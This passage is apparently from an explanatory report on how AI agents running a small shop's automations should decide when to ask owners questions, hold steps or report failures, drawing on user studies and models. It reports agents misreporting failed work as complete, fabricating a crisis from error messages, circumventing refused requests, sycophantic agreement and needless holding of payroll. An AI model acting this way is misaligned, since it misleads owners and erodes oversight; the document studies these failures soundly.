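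A second test used ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less and relied on corrections, while the comparison methods asked more. This supports acting first when the owner can easily undo a mistake. Ordinary reasoning models didn't weigh the choice well. With more time to reason, they generally asked fewer questions, but their answers didn't consistently improve.

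Both tests used simulated users. REVOIR also calculates a question's value from only the next action after the answer. That is a serious limitation for automations, since an agent that considered only the next night would miss most of the loss from the invoice rule.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Another common method is to choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as entropy. Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. If the agent has no idea whether the owner wants the logo on the letters, the chances are 50:50 and the answer provides 1 bit of information. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the nightly repeats are a mistake, the answer provides only about 0.47 bits. An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the logo, even though the repeats matter far more, because a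 reliable answer about them would save 0.1 × $2,400 = $240 on average.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches by testing a version of REVOIR whose goal was information gain. On the ambiguous questions, using a small model, ordinary REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 (out of 1) after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. The difference in quality was small, so ordinary REVOIR's main advantage was fewer interruptions.

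Information gain can still help if the uncertainty concerns the goal itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They used tau-bench, a test in which agents use tools to help simulated shop and airline customers, and made the customers' requests vague. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model, called a clarifier, either asks the customer something or stays silent. Its reward in training was

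*R* = (1/*n*) × [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)],

where the goal is a written description of what the customer really wants and *n* is its length in tokens (word fragments). The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal seem more likely, and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask. The simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so vague questions earned little.

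Deng and colleagues then paired the clarifier with five different agents:

| Clarifier | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger model, without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Small model trained on information gain | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier added only 0.3 steps per task. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, but with only 50 tasks that is fewer than three extra successes per agent. Deng and colleagues also gave one agent the customer's full intentions from the start. It succeeded on 18% of tasks, compared with 17.8% with the clarifier and 15.4% with neither. Asking questions therefore gave this agent nearly all the benefit it could get from better information, but the agent, which is weak by current standards, failed most tasks for other reasons. As the researchers allowed more questions,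 success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

This method is hard to apply to automations for two reasons. Training requires the true goal, which nobody has written down for a lay owner's automation. The clarifier also asks questions only after a tool call has returned a result, which is too late if that call deleted something.

The agent also has options besides acting and asking. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that chooses between acting directly, verifying, trying the action in a sandbox, asking for clarification, seeking approval and abstaining. For each option, it multiplies the remaining chance of failure by how serious the failure would be, adds penalties for computing and for bothering the user, and picks the option with the lowest total. For the invoice rule, a dry run takes almost no computing and needs no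 one's attention, so the agent should do one before it asks. The result would also help it ask a better question.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) bases its estimates on experience. The method saves a task at a decision point, lets an agent try each available action from there, and records whether the agent succeeded, how much interaction it needed and whether it made a critical error. A model then learns to predict these outcomes in new situations. The paper also shows that trying each action only once can produce the wrong ranking, because chance affects the results.

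### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, provide some evidence on whether agents ask too much or too little. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories, a scheme they call MANDATE. They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read about five of the categories, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

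| Failure | Reddit cases | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 90 (1.4%) | 15 of 17 people had experienced it |
| Asking when it should have proceeded | 81 (1.2%) | Average severity 1.93 |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 276 (4.2%) | Among the severe failures that are hard to notice |

Users therefore report both excessive agreement and excessive escalation. Excessive agreement was among the failures people had experienced most often, though it wasn't one of the five categories that Mittal and colleagues single out as unusually severe or mild. Needless questions were one of the mild categories, with an average seriousness rating of 1.93, which is just below "slightly serious" and significantly lower than for the other failures. This supports a small value for *c*, at least for a single question.

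On Reddit, complaints about an agent that failed to ask outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one, but that doesn't show that the failure is three times as common. Mittal and colleagues warn that people post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and they found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of their participants had experienced it. Nearly half of the participants were software engineers, and much of the Reddit material concerns coding, but a shop owner might find a question about triggers far more annoying than an engineer would.

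Excessive agreement also lowers *r*. Suppose the agent asks about the nightly notices and the owner, in a hurry, replies "it's fine, it only sends one". An overly agreeable agent will accept this and keep sending them, even though the dry run shows that the owner is wrong about what the rule does. The agent should instead point out the mistake once and then accept the owner's decision.

### What the formula leaves out

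The formula treats each question separately, but owners have limited patience. In Cobb and colleagues' study, an agent that asked about every flagged rule would have asked each owner about 15 questions on average. The fifteenth would probably try the owner's patience more than the first and get a less careful answer, so *c* would rise and *r* would fall. The formula can also undervalue a question, because one answer might reveal the same mistake in several of the owner's rules.

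The most serious weakness is that *p* and *L* are guesses. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* notes that models' confidence is often badly calibrated and that costs are usually given only in words, such as "hard to undo". *CASEL* uses separate symbols for the true values and the agent's estimates, and its controller has only the estimates.

Rough guesses are often good enough. With *p* at 0.3, the invoice question is worth asking as long as *L* is more than about $65, so the estimate of $2,400 could be over 30 times too high without changing the decision. The newsletter decision is much closer, since it would change if *L* were $8.50 instead of $5. If both figures are roughly right, the wrong choice there costs only a dollar or so. The danger is that the agent badly underestimates a loss, for example because one of the "newsletters" is a tax notice. LookOut let its users enter their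 own values for each outcome, and a shop owner could similarly say during setup which messages they must not miss.

Estimating *p* is harder, because the agent must notice a possible problem before it can judge how likely it is. If the agent notices nothing odd about the nightly notices, it will set *p* close to zero and send them, however large *L* is.

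## Asking so that a non-expert can answer

The person who made a mistake in an automation may not understand a question about it, as with the shop owner and the choice between an event and a state. Research on how people without training repair their own rules, spreadsheets and web tools shows which questions they can answer. Most of this research predates AI agents, and the questions came from conventional software.

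### Judging results instead of rules

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues spent 84 hours watching 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated house (*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, 2022). Each person got five sets of rules that were nearly right. In one, a blind opened when it was dark outside, and in another, the garage door sometimes stayed open. Everyone had first taken a tutorial that covered events and states.

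Ten participants had only the rules and an editor. On four of the five tasks, at most two of them found a fully correct fix. Five did on the easiest task, which only required changing a time. In 21 of their 50 sessions, the participant misunderstood how the parts of a rule work together, and all 21 ended without a correct fix. Some people thought they could cancel a bad rule by adding one with the opposite action. Programming experience didn't always help. Seven people gave up on the garage door task because they were determined to write a loop, which the rule language doesn't allow, and six of them had programmed before.

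Another ten participants picked a device and an action, then clicked on a timeline of the house's history to mark when the action should or shouldn't have happened. A person can know that a blind shouldn't have opened last night without understanding the rule that opened it. A program then searched for rule changes that fitted the marks and offered several to choose from. Participants were confused about rule logic in 23 sessions, but 14 of those ended with a correct fix.

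For the last ten, the program worked out the complaints itself from what people undid by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. This failed when nobody was there to react. In the task where a gate stayed open overnight, the program didn't offer a correct fix in any of the ten sessions. An agent that runs while its owner is away would have the same problem.

Participants in both assisted groups still had to choose between fixes written as rules, and this caused new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted 28 misreadings in the group that marked the timeline, compared with one in the group that edited rules by hand. In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, the participant rejected every correct fix. The software could show what would have happened under each fix, but participants looked at this in only nine sessions. An agent should therefore put the consequences in the question itself,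 so the owner doesn't have to open anything to see them.

An agent could avoid showing rules at all by asking about a few more results. Suppose it lists the five final notices that one customer would get from Monday to Friday, and the owner crosses out the last four. The owner may want one notice per invoice, one per week, or notices only on Mondays. Two more examples distinguish these:

| Should this notice go out? | One per invoice | One per week | Mondays only |
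|---|---|---|---|
| A second notice to the same customer the next Monday | No | Yes | Yes |
| A first notice to a customer whose invoice passes 30 days on Wednesday, sent that night | Yes | Yes | No |

The owner only has to answer yes or no about two letters, and each wish gives a different pair of answers.

### Explaining how the trouble arises

When several rules cause a problem together, a list of results may not be enough. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes EUDebug, a tool that warns people about such problems as they write a rule. It highlights the rules involved and can simulate them one step at a time. Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 rules that the researchers had chosen to cause two contradictions, two duplications and an endless loop. In the loop, three rules kept copying the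 same photo between a phone, Dropbox and Facebook.

Participants who saw only the warning explained the problem correctly 78% of the time, compared with 84% for those who also ran the simulation. For the loop, the figures were 50% (four of eight people) and 71% (five of seven), but these groups were small. Participants chose whether to run the simulation, so it may not have caused the difference.

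People who used the simulation most often said that it let them see all the steps. In five of the 28 uses, they said it reminded them of a rule they had entered earlier. They had entered that rule less than an hour before. A shop owner asked about two rules may have written one of them a year ago, so the question should restate what both rules do.

People also need help finding the fault. In *How end-user programmers debug visual web-based programs* (2019), Kuttal, Sarma and colleagues studied 16 students who had used at least one web language but had little or no training in computer science. The students repaired mashups, small programs that combine data from several websites, in Yahoo! Pipes, a visual tool that has since closed. Eight had only the ordinary tool and spent 73% of their time looking for information. The other eight also had a list of faults, highlighting on the faulty blocks,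 hints, and error messages in plain language, such as "Website not found" instead of a message containing the code 404.

| Type of fault | Fixed with the ordinary tool | Fixed with the added help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool gave an error message | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Ordinary tool gave no message | 3 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The added help included the location of each fault, so the gain can't be credited to the plain wording alone. The gain was largest for silent faults, which most resemble the invoice rule. Such faults are also common. Kuttal, Sarma and Rothermel analyzed 25,734 mashups in *Debugging Support for End-User Mashup Programming* (2013) and found faults in more than 64%. Of the faulty mashups, 54% had at least one faulty block that produced no error message.

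An agent that has done a dry run knows which rule, customers and nights are involved. It should give the owner those details, because an owner who gets only a general warning will have to search for them.

### Surprise, explain, reward

Owners who think a rule is fine have little reason to check it. Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State University developed a strategy called "surprise, explain, reward" to encourage such checking. *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, 2003) applies it to spreadsheets, to get people to state which values a cell may hold so that the software can flag any others.

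Suppose a payroll sheet has a cell for the hours someone worked on Monday. When the user asks for help with testing, the software tries out some values and suggests that the cell may range from −1 to 0, which is surprising because nobody works −1 hours. If the user points at the suggestion, the software briefly explains that they can correct the range to protect against bad values. The user changes it to 0 to 8 and is rewarded immediately, as the software circles the −1 still in the cell.

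Sixteen business students tested two spreadsheets this way. The researchers never mentioned the feature, but 15 of the students used it. Together they entered 279 ranges, 95% of them correctly. On the first spreadsheet, they made 74% of their entries by editing the software's guesses. On the second, this fell to 33%, because they had learned to enter ranges unprompted. The study shows that people will check their work if something makes them curious, but without a comparison group it can't show how many more faults they find as a result.

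The dry run of the invoice rule is enough to surprise the owner, because it shows one customer getting five "final" notices in a week. An agent doesn't need to create surprise by making bad guesses on purpose, which would be risky because an owner in a hurry might accept one. After the owner answers, the agent can run the same week again and show 40 notices instead of 200, which gives the owner a reward for answering.

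How the software interrupts people also matters. *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging* (Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) compared those 16 students with 22 new ones, who got the same on-screen markers plus pop-up messages they had to close.

| Measure | Markers only | Markers and pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the feature answered correctly | 67% | 46% |
| Bugs fixed per minute, second spreadsheet | 0.264 | 0.163 |
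| Own rating predicted how many bugs they had fixed | Yes | No |

The pop-ups contained the same text as the explanations that students could open for themselves, so the extra exposure didn't help them learn. Robertson and colleagues suspect that the interruptions disrupted short-term memory and led people to use simpler checks.

The researchers ran the two groups at different times, and the pop-up group had to close 46 messages on average, far more than a sensible agent would send. The result still supports putting minor doubts in a note beside the rule or in a regular report. But a note only works if somebody is looking at the screen, so if 40 letters are about to go out and the owner is elsewhere, the agent has to send a message.

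### Letting owners say what they expect

An owner can also state in advance what should happen, and software can then check whether it does. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) does this for web apps that people create by describing them to an AI system. In one example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the page shows "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. The app's owner can click the "Apply" button and then the total to indicate that the button should change the total. FlowCheck turns those clicks into a formal condition and checks the app's code against it, so the owner doesn't have to read the code.

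The researchers wrote 14 to 21 such expectations for each of four apps, then had an AI agent plant 30 faults that broke some of them. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. The researchers also had three language models look for bugs, using three prompts. The best combination of model and prompt caught 26, and models sometimes found a fault but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

The comparison favours FlowCheck, because it had the exact expectations that the faults broke, while the models had at most a list of features and some edge cases to check. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The result shows that a conventional program can reliably check an expectation once somebody has stated it, but not that lay people can state the right ones, because Vir and colleagues haven't yet tested users, though they plan to.

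FlowCheck checks the effects of a single action, so it couldn't count letters over several nights. But the same approach would work for the invoice rule. If the owner says "no invoice should get more than one final notice", a simple program can check that before every run, even if the agent has forgotten the conversation.

### How to word the question

These studies suggest a procedure, though none of them tested it as a whole.

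1. **Show the consequence on real data.** The agent describes what will happen to the owner's own customers, files or devices, with numbers and dates.
2. **Offer two or three outcomes.** The owner chooses between results and never has to compare rules. One option should let them answer in their own words, in case the agent has misunderstood.
3. **Name a default.** The agent says what it will do if it gets no answer, and by when.
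4. **Ask once.** It combines related doubts in one message and doesn't repeat the question at every run.
5. **Record the answer.** It saves the owner's choice with the automation, together with the figures the owner saw.

A poor question about the invoice rule would be:

> Your trigger is state-based and will re-fire on every evaluation cycle. Enable deduplication?

The owner would have to understand four technical terms to answer properly, but could click "yes" or "no" without understanding any of them. A question in plain language can still miss the problem. "Are you sure you want to send final notices to customers who are more than 30 days late?" is easy to read, but it is about the part of the rule that is right. The owner would truthfully say yes, and the nightly letters would continue.

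A better question would be:

> Tonight the overdue-invoice rule will send a final notice to 40 customers. It will then send them another every night until they pay, so anyone who hasn't paid by Friday will have received five. A final notice normally goes out only once. Which do you want?
>
> - One final notice per invoice
> - A final notice every night until the customer pays
> - Something else (please describe it)
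>
> Tonight's notices will go out either way. If you haven't answered by 6 p.m. tomorrow, I'll hold the repeats until you do. Customers who become overdue in the meantime will still get their first notice.

The owner can't answer this question with "yes" out of habit, because "yes" isn't one of the choices. The agent pushes back by saying what is normal, which explains its doubt without calling the owner's rule wrong and leaves nightly letters as a real option. A question such as "Do you really want to pester your customers?" might talk an owner out of a rule they chose deliberately.

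Defaults influence people too, because a busy owner may leave them in place. The agent should therefore choose the default that is easiest to undo, even if it thinks the owner would probably prefer another outcome. Here, holding the notice is easiest to undo, because the agent can still send it later, and it is also what the owner probably wants.

The agent should save the record outside the conversation, so that it can't disappear as Summer Yue's instruction did. For the invoice rule, the agent might write "One final notice per invoice; owner chose this after seeing 40 customers and five nights." A program can enforce the first half, and a later agent can learn from the second half what the owner knew at the time.

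### What happens when agents ask too often

People stop reading questions if they get too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

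Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog that summarised Anthropic's data, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the results to justify making automatic review the default. Shop owners may also behave differently from people using a coding tool. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people out.

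The content of the prompts makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

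An agent that learns from its owner's answers could also mistake repeated approvals for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such approvals may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Twenty quick approvals in a row are therefore poor evidence that the owner wants the agent to stop asking. The paper suggests designing prompts to show whether the user could recover from an action, and to warn more strongly when they couldn't.

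One remedy is to have the user review a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent shows everything it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it. Anthropic says this focuses the user's attention on the overall strategy, where people most want to exercise judgement. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

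For a standing automation, this review should happen at setup. But a plan can hide the same mistake that a rule can. The owner will probably approve "Every night, e-mail a final notice to each customer who is more than 30 days late" unless the plan includes a sample week of results, which would show the same customers getting a notice every night. A single review also lets the agent rank its doubts. If software has flagged 15 of an owner's rules, the agent can ask about the two that matter and list the rest underneath.

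### When to accept the answer

If the owner has seen what a rule will do and still wants it, the agent should stop objecting, even if the choice looks odd. In the EUDebug study, two rules both turned on the kitchen lamp when the owner came home, one of them with changing colours. The software flagged this as a duplication, but 12 of the 15 participants kept both rules, and 11 of those 12 could explain why it wasn't a problem. One said what mattered was that the lamp came on. The software put a pair of rules that would have posted two similar tweets in the same category, yet 13 of the 15 rejected that pair, so only the owner can say which duplicates are a nuisance.

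The agent should trust an answer less if it depends on a false belief about the rule. All three participants who kept the photo loop had misunderstood it, and one was sure that the problem would never occur. If the shop owner chooses nightly notices thinking that each customer gets only one, the agent should correct this once, by showing the five dated letters that one named customer would receive. After that, the agent should accept the owner's decision, unless the harm to other people is serious enough for it to refuse.

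Accepting the owner's answer also means not pursuing the same aim in another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but it carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit they had tried to set. Likewise, if the owner has chosen nightly notices, the agent shouldn't delay them or soften their wording.

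The agent can ask again if something relevant changes, for example if a customer complains, the shop introduces instalments, or the list grows from 40 customers to 400. The record includes the figures the owner saw, so the agent can compare them with the current ones. If they are much the same, the owner's answer still applies.

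## What to do when nobody is there to answer

Many automations run at night or while the owner is busy, so an agent with a doubt often has to act before it gets an answer. This will happen less often if the agent asks most of its questions at setup.

### Asking while the owner is still there

Asking a question at setup delays no run, so *d* in the cost formula is zero. *L* is at its largest because the answer can still prevent every loss that a fault would cause later.

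An experiment on one-off tasks shows that an answer can become less useful once work has begun. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested agents on 84 tasks that each lacked a detail, which was supplied at a chosen point in the work. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the set of tasks where timing mattered most.

| When the agent got the detail | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
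|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In tests, agents needed to know the goal almost immediately but could wait somewhat longer for a missing input, such as which data to use. The groups were small, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. In a standing automation, even a late answer helps the next run.

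The researchers also let three models ask questions at any point. Two asked their first question about halfway through on average, and the third never asked. A product therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to raise doubts early, but it can require a check before the first run.

The agent should also ask during setup what to do if it can't reach the owner later. The owner can't foresee every doubt, but can say that wages must go out on Friday whatever happens, or name a colleague to contact.

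### What remains for a run at 3 a.m.

An agent can't ask at setup about facts that don't exist yet. Suppose the shop owner has chosen to send one final notice per invoice. At 3 a.m., while the owner is asleep, the agent finds 40 newly overdue invoices, and one has the note "special terms" without saying what the terms are.

| Option | In this case | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the records | Search old e-mails for the terms | Somebody probably wrote the answer down |
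| Finish the unaffected part | Send the other 39 notices | The doubt concerns only some steps or cases |
| Use a stated default after a time limit | Tell the owner that the notice will go out on Thursday at noon unless they object | The owner has had a fair chance to answer, and waiting longer would do more harm than the default |
| Hold the doubtful step | Keep back the 40th notice | Waiting costs little and a mistake would be hard to undo |
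| Stop and report failure | Send nothing, because tonight's payment records didn't load | The fault makes every step doubtful |

The agent can combine these options. Here it can send the 39 notices, leave the owner a message, and search the e-mails while it holds back the last notice.

Before finishing part of a job, the agent has to check that the parts are separate. If an automation moves a booking by cancelling the old date and reserving a new one, an agent that is unsure of the new date shouldn't start by cancelling. The agent also has to report what it left out. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a separate category for agents that omit the affected part without asking or explaining. An owner who sees 39 notices in the outbox and no message from the agent will assume that 39 invoices were overdue.

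### How long to search before asking

When an agent can't confirm something, *Designing for Doubt* recommends making one limited check, then either continuing or handing the matter to a person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how many checks are worthwhile. In their model, each agent lacks one fact and time passes in equal periods. In each period, the agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the fact. It can also send a question, which stays open while the agent continues searching or working. The person is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. If the agent finds the fact first, it withdraws the question.

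The agent doesn't know whether the fact is in the records at all. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

If *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, then out of 100 invoices with unexplained special terms, 60 have their terms in the e-mails. The first search finds 30 of them, so *q*(0) = 0.30. Of the 70 invoices left, 30 still have terms to find. The second search finds 15 of those 30, so *q*(1) = 15/70, or about 0.21. The third finds 7.5 of the remaining 55, so *q*(2) is about 0.14. Each failure makes it more likely that nobody wrote the terms down.

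For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that a policy with two thresholds is optimal. One threshold is the number of failed searches after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for the answer. With a question open and the person unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time in answering, and *w* the cost of one period's delay. The average wait is 1/*a* periods, so the bracket is what a successful search saves.

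In the paper's example, *w* and η are 1, *c* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5. The bracket equals 3, so the agent keeps searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on how much the question itself disturbs the person:

| Cost of sending the question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

At 3 a.m., a phone call disturbs the owner far more than an e-mail they will read at breakfast. Under the model, the agent should therefore send the e-mail at once and search while it waits. It should also search for longer, because the wait is longer. If the owner is available in only one period in 20, the bracket rises to 21 and the agent should continue until eight searches have failed.

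Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask its question sooner than an agent with none, because searching takes time away from the other work and waiting for an answer doesn't. They compare two agents that can each find out with one search whether the fact is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. With the costs above and a cost of 1 for sending a question, the agent with nothing else to do should search first. The agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, and the chance that it needs the person's answer rises from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is well designed.

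Several agents may also need answers from the same owner at once. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B's answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the owner should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the owner can give, it can be better to answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the owner free for the third task. The paper's method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In tests on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible.

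| Compared with | Average cost saved |
|---|---|
| Always asking, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always asking, in random order | 30.6% |
| Searching once, then asking | 28.7% |
| Weighing search against asking for each task separately | 1.1% |

The last row matters most for a shop owner with a few automations. Nearly all the benefit comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task. Coordination adds little until there are many tasks; with 48, it saved 12.1%.

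The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers while a script played the human. The agents chose correctly every time, and the new method had the lowest or joint-lowest average cost in all four settings. However, each setting had only ten cases, and the documents made a successful search easy to recognise.

### Where the model doesn't fit a lay owner

Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answers are always correct, but a shop owner may misremember what they agreed with a customer. As in the off-switch game, such mistakes make asking less worthwhile, and a good record of the agreement may be better evidence than the owner's memory.

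The model also assumes that whatever a successful search finds is correct. A mistake here can do more damage, because the agent withdraws its question and the owner never gets a chance to correct it. For example, the agent might find an e-mail from two years ago that gave the customer 60 days, although the owner agreed to 90 last month. An agent that settles a doubt from the records should therefore include what it found, and the date of the record, in its next report.

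Real owners are also available in stretches rather than at random. They sleep for eight hours and may then answer five questions in a row, so the agent should have its questions ready by morning. The probabilities are also guesses. When the researchers gave their method wrong probabilities, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was about 10% too high.

In the model, an agent searches or waits until it has the fact it needs, and never acts on a guess. A real automation may have a deadline, so the agent also needs to know what to do if it reaches the deadline without that fact.

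### The harm done by holding

Holding a step can harm people who depend on it, even though doing nothing looks safe. If an agent holds a payroll run over a weekend because one timesheet looks odd, a dozen employees may miss their rent payments.

The agent can choose a default by comparing the expected loss from carrying out the step with the expected loss from holding it until the owner is likely to answer. Let *p* now be the chance that the step is wrong, *F* the loss from carrying out a wrong step, and *H* the expected loss from holding the step. Holding is better if *p* × *F* is greater than *H*.

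Suppose there is a 60% chance that the special terms on the invoice give the customer longer to pay. A final notice sent in error would cost the shop $50 in goodwill, and each day's delay costs $1. Sending the notice has an expected loss of 0.6 × $50 = $30, so holding it is better as long as the owner answers within 30 days.

The best choice is different for the payroll. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody entered one employee's overtime twice. If they did and the shop pays it, the shop loses about $200 that it can't recover. Holding the whole payroll costs the staff and the shop $1,200 in late fees and hardship, whether or not the overtime is right. If the agent holds only the disputed overtime and the employee did work those hours, the delay costs the employee $60.

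| Default | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pay everything | 0.5 × $200 = $100 |
| Hold the whole payroll | $1,200 |
| Pay everything except the disputed overtime | 0.5 × $60 = $30 |

These figures are invented, but the options would rank the same even with large errors in them. Holding everything is by far the worst choice, even though the agent has good reason to doubt the timesheet. The less the agent holds, the less harm the delay does.

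The time limit for an answer should depend on when waiting starts to do harm. If the bank needs the wage file by 4 p.m. on Friday, an agent that first looks at the timesheets at 3:30 gives the owner only half an hour to reply. It could check them on Wednesday instead, when a question can still wait overnight.

Some losses can't be put in a table. Suppose an automation reminds the owner's father to take two tablets every evening, and the agent finds a note saying that the doctor has changed the dose. If the agent holds the reminder, he could miss a dose, and if it sends the reminder unchanged, he could take the wrong one. The agent shouldn't work out a new dose. It could contact the owner at once and send the father a reminder that gives no number and tells him to check the current prescription. The owner should agree to a fallback like this at setup and name a second person to call, because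 an estimate made on the spot is a poor basis for a medical decision.

### Timed defaults and questions that wait

Software that runs agents needs a rule for unanswered requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists three: treat silence as a refusal after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Treating silence as a refusal keeps the run from stalling, but it makes the decision for the person, and for the payroll a refusal would be the most harmful answer.

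Each question can have a timed default that suits it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages between people and agents. The format includes a short question, called a whisper, with a fixed set of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one example, an employee asks a company's HR bot whether parental leave is the same for adoption. The bot asks the HR team, which can choose "yes-same", "no-different" or "needs-case-by-case". If nobody answers by 5 p.m., "needs-case-by-case" applies. This default is cautious because it commits the company to nothing and leaves the decision to a person.

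The sample code saves the reply to the bot's knowledge base only if somebody answered. Similarly, if an agent running the invoice rule holds a notice because the owner didn't reply, it shouldn't record that the owner wants such notices held. Two versions of the CHAP software pass a shared set of tests that check whether they handle the messages correctly, but nobody has yet tested whether people answer in time or whether the defaults suit them.

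*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) lets a stand-in answer for the absent person in a software project. If the stand-in's confidence is below 0.6, the question stays open. Its answers are provisional until the person accepts them, and if the person rejects one, the agent redoes the work. That is reasonable for code, but a shop can't take back a letter it has already sent.

If a decision can wait, the agent can keep the question open until the user returns, as *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends for ongoing tasks. The paper's desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows the question at the edge of the screen without interrupting the user's typing, and keeps it there until the user reads or dismisses it. The paper demonstrates Orvlet in a few scenarios, such as playing music and comparing share prices, but reports no user study. For an automation, dismissing the message shouldn't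 count as an answer, since an owner may clear the screen without deciding anything. Held steps also need a review date, or the 40th invoice could stay unpaid for a year because the owner forgot the question.

### Failing loudly

An agent that stops must make sure somebody finds out. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a daily digest that runs on a schedule with nobody present. Whoever sets it up decides in advance which tools the agent may use, which folder it works in and how many steps it may take. The agent must end its last message with a line that begins "RESULT:" and gives the file's name and the number of items in it. If that line is missing, or the agent runs out of steps or can't finish, the run counts as failed. The scheduler can then try again or alert someone. The paper presents this as a working example and includes no measurements.

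A required line shows when an agent has stopped partway, but not when it wrongly reports that it has finished. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents on long programming jobs, agents reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of the steps they failed. A separate program should check the result where it can. For the invoice rule, it could compare the number of notices in the outbox with the number of newly overdue invoices.

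An agent can also turn an error into a believable report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, which Wu built and ran. In one incident, error messages got into the notes that a language model was meant to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest. In the shop, if payment records failed to load, the agent could similarly report that no invoices are overdue.

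Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that the automatic checks had missed. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person noticed by reading the output. This is one system, and the study left out every failure that the checks caught, so the figures don't show how well such checks work in general. They do suggest that a lay owner, who won't read logs, needs reports that make a failure easy to recognise. For example:

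> Last night's overdue-invoice run failed. I couldn't load the payment records to check who has paid, so I sent no notices. I'll try again at 9 a.m. and tell you whether it worked.

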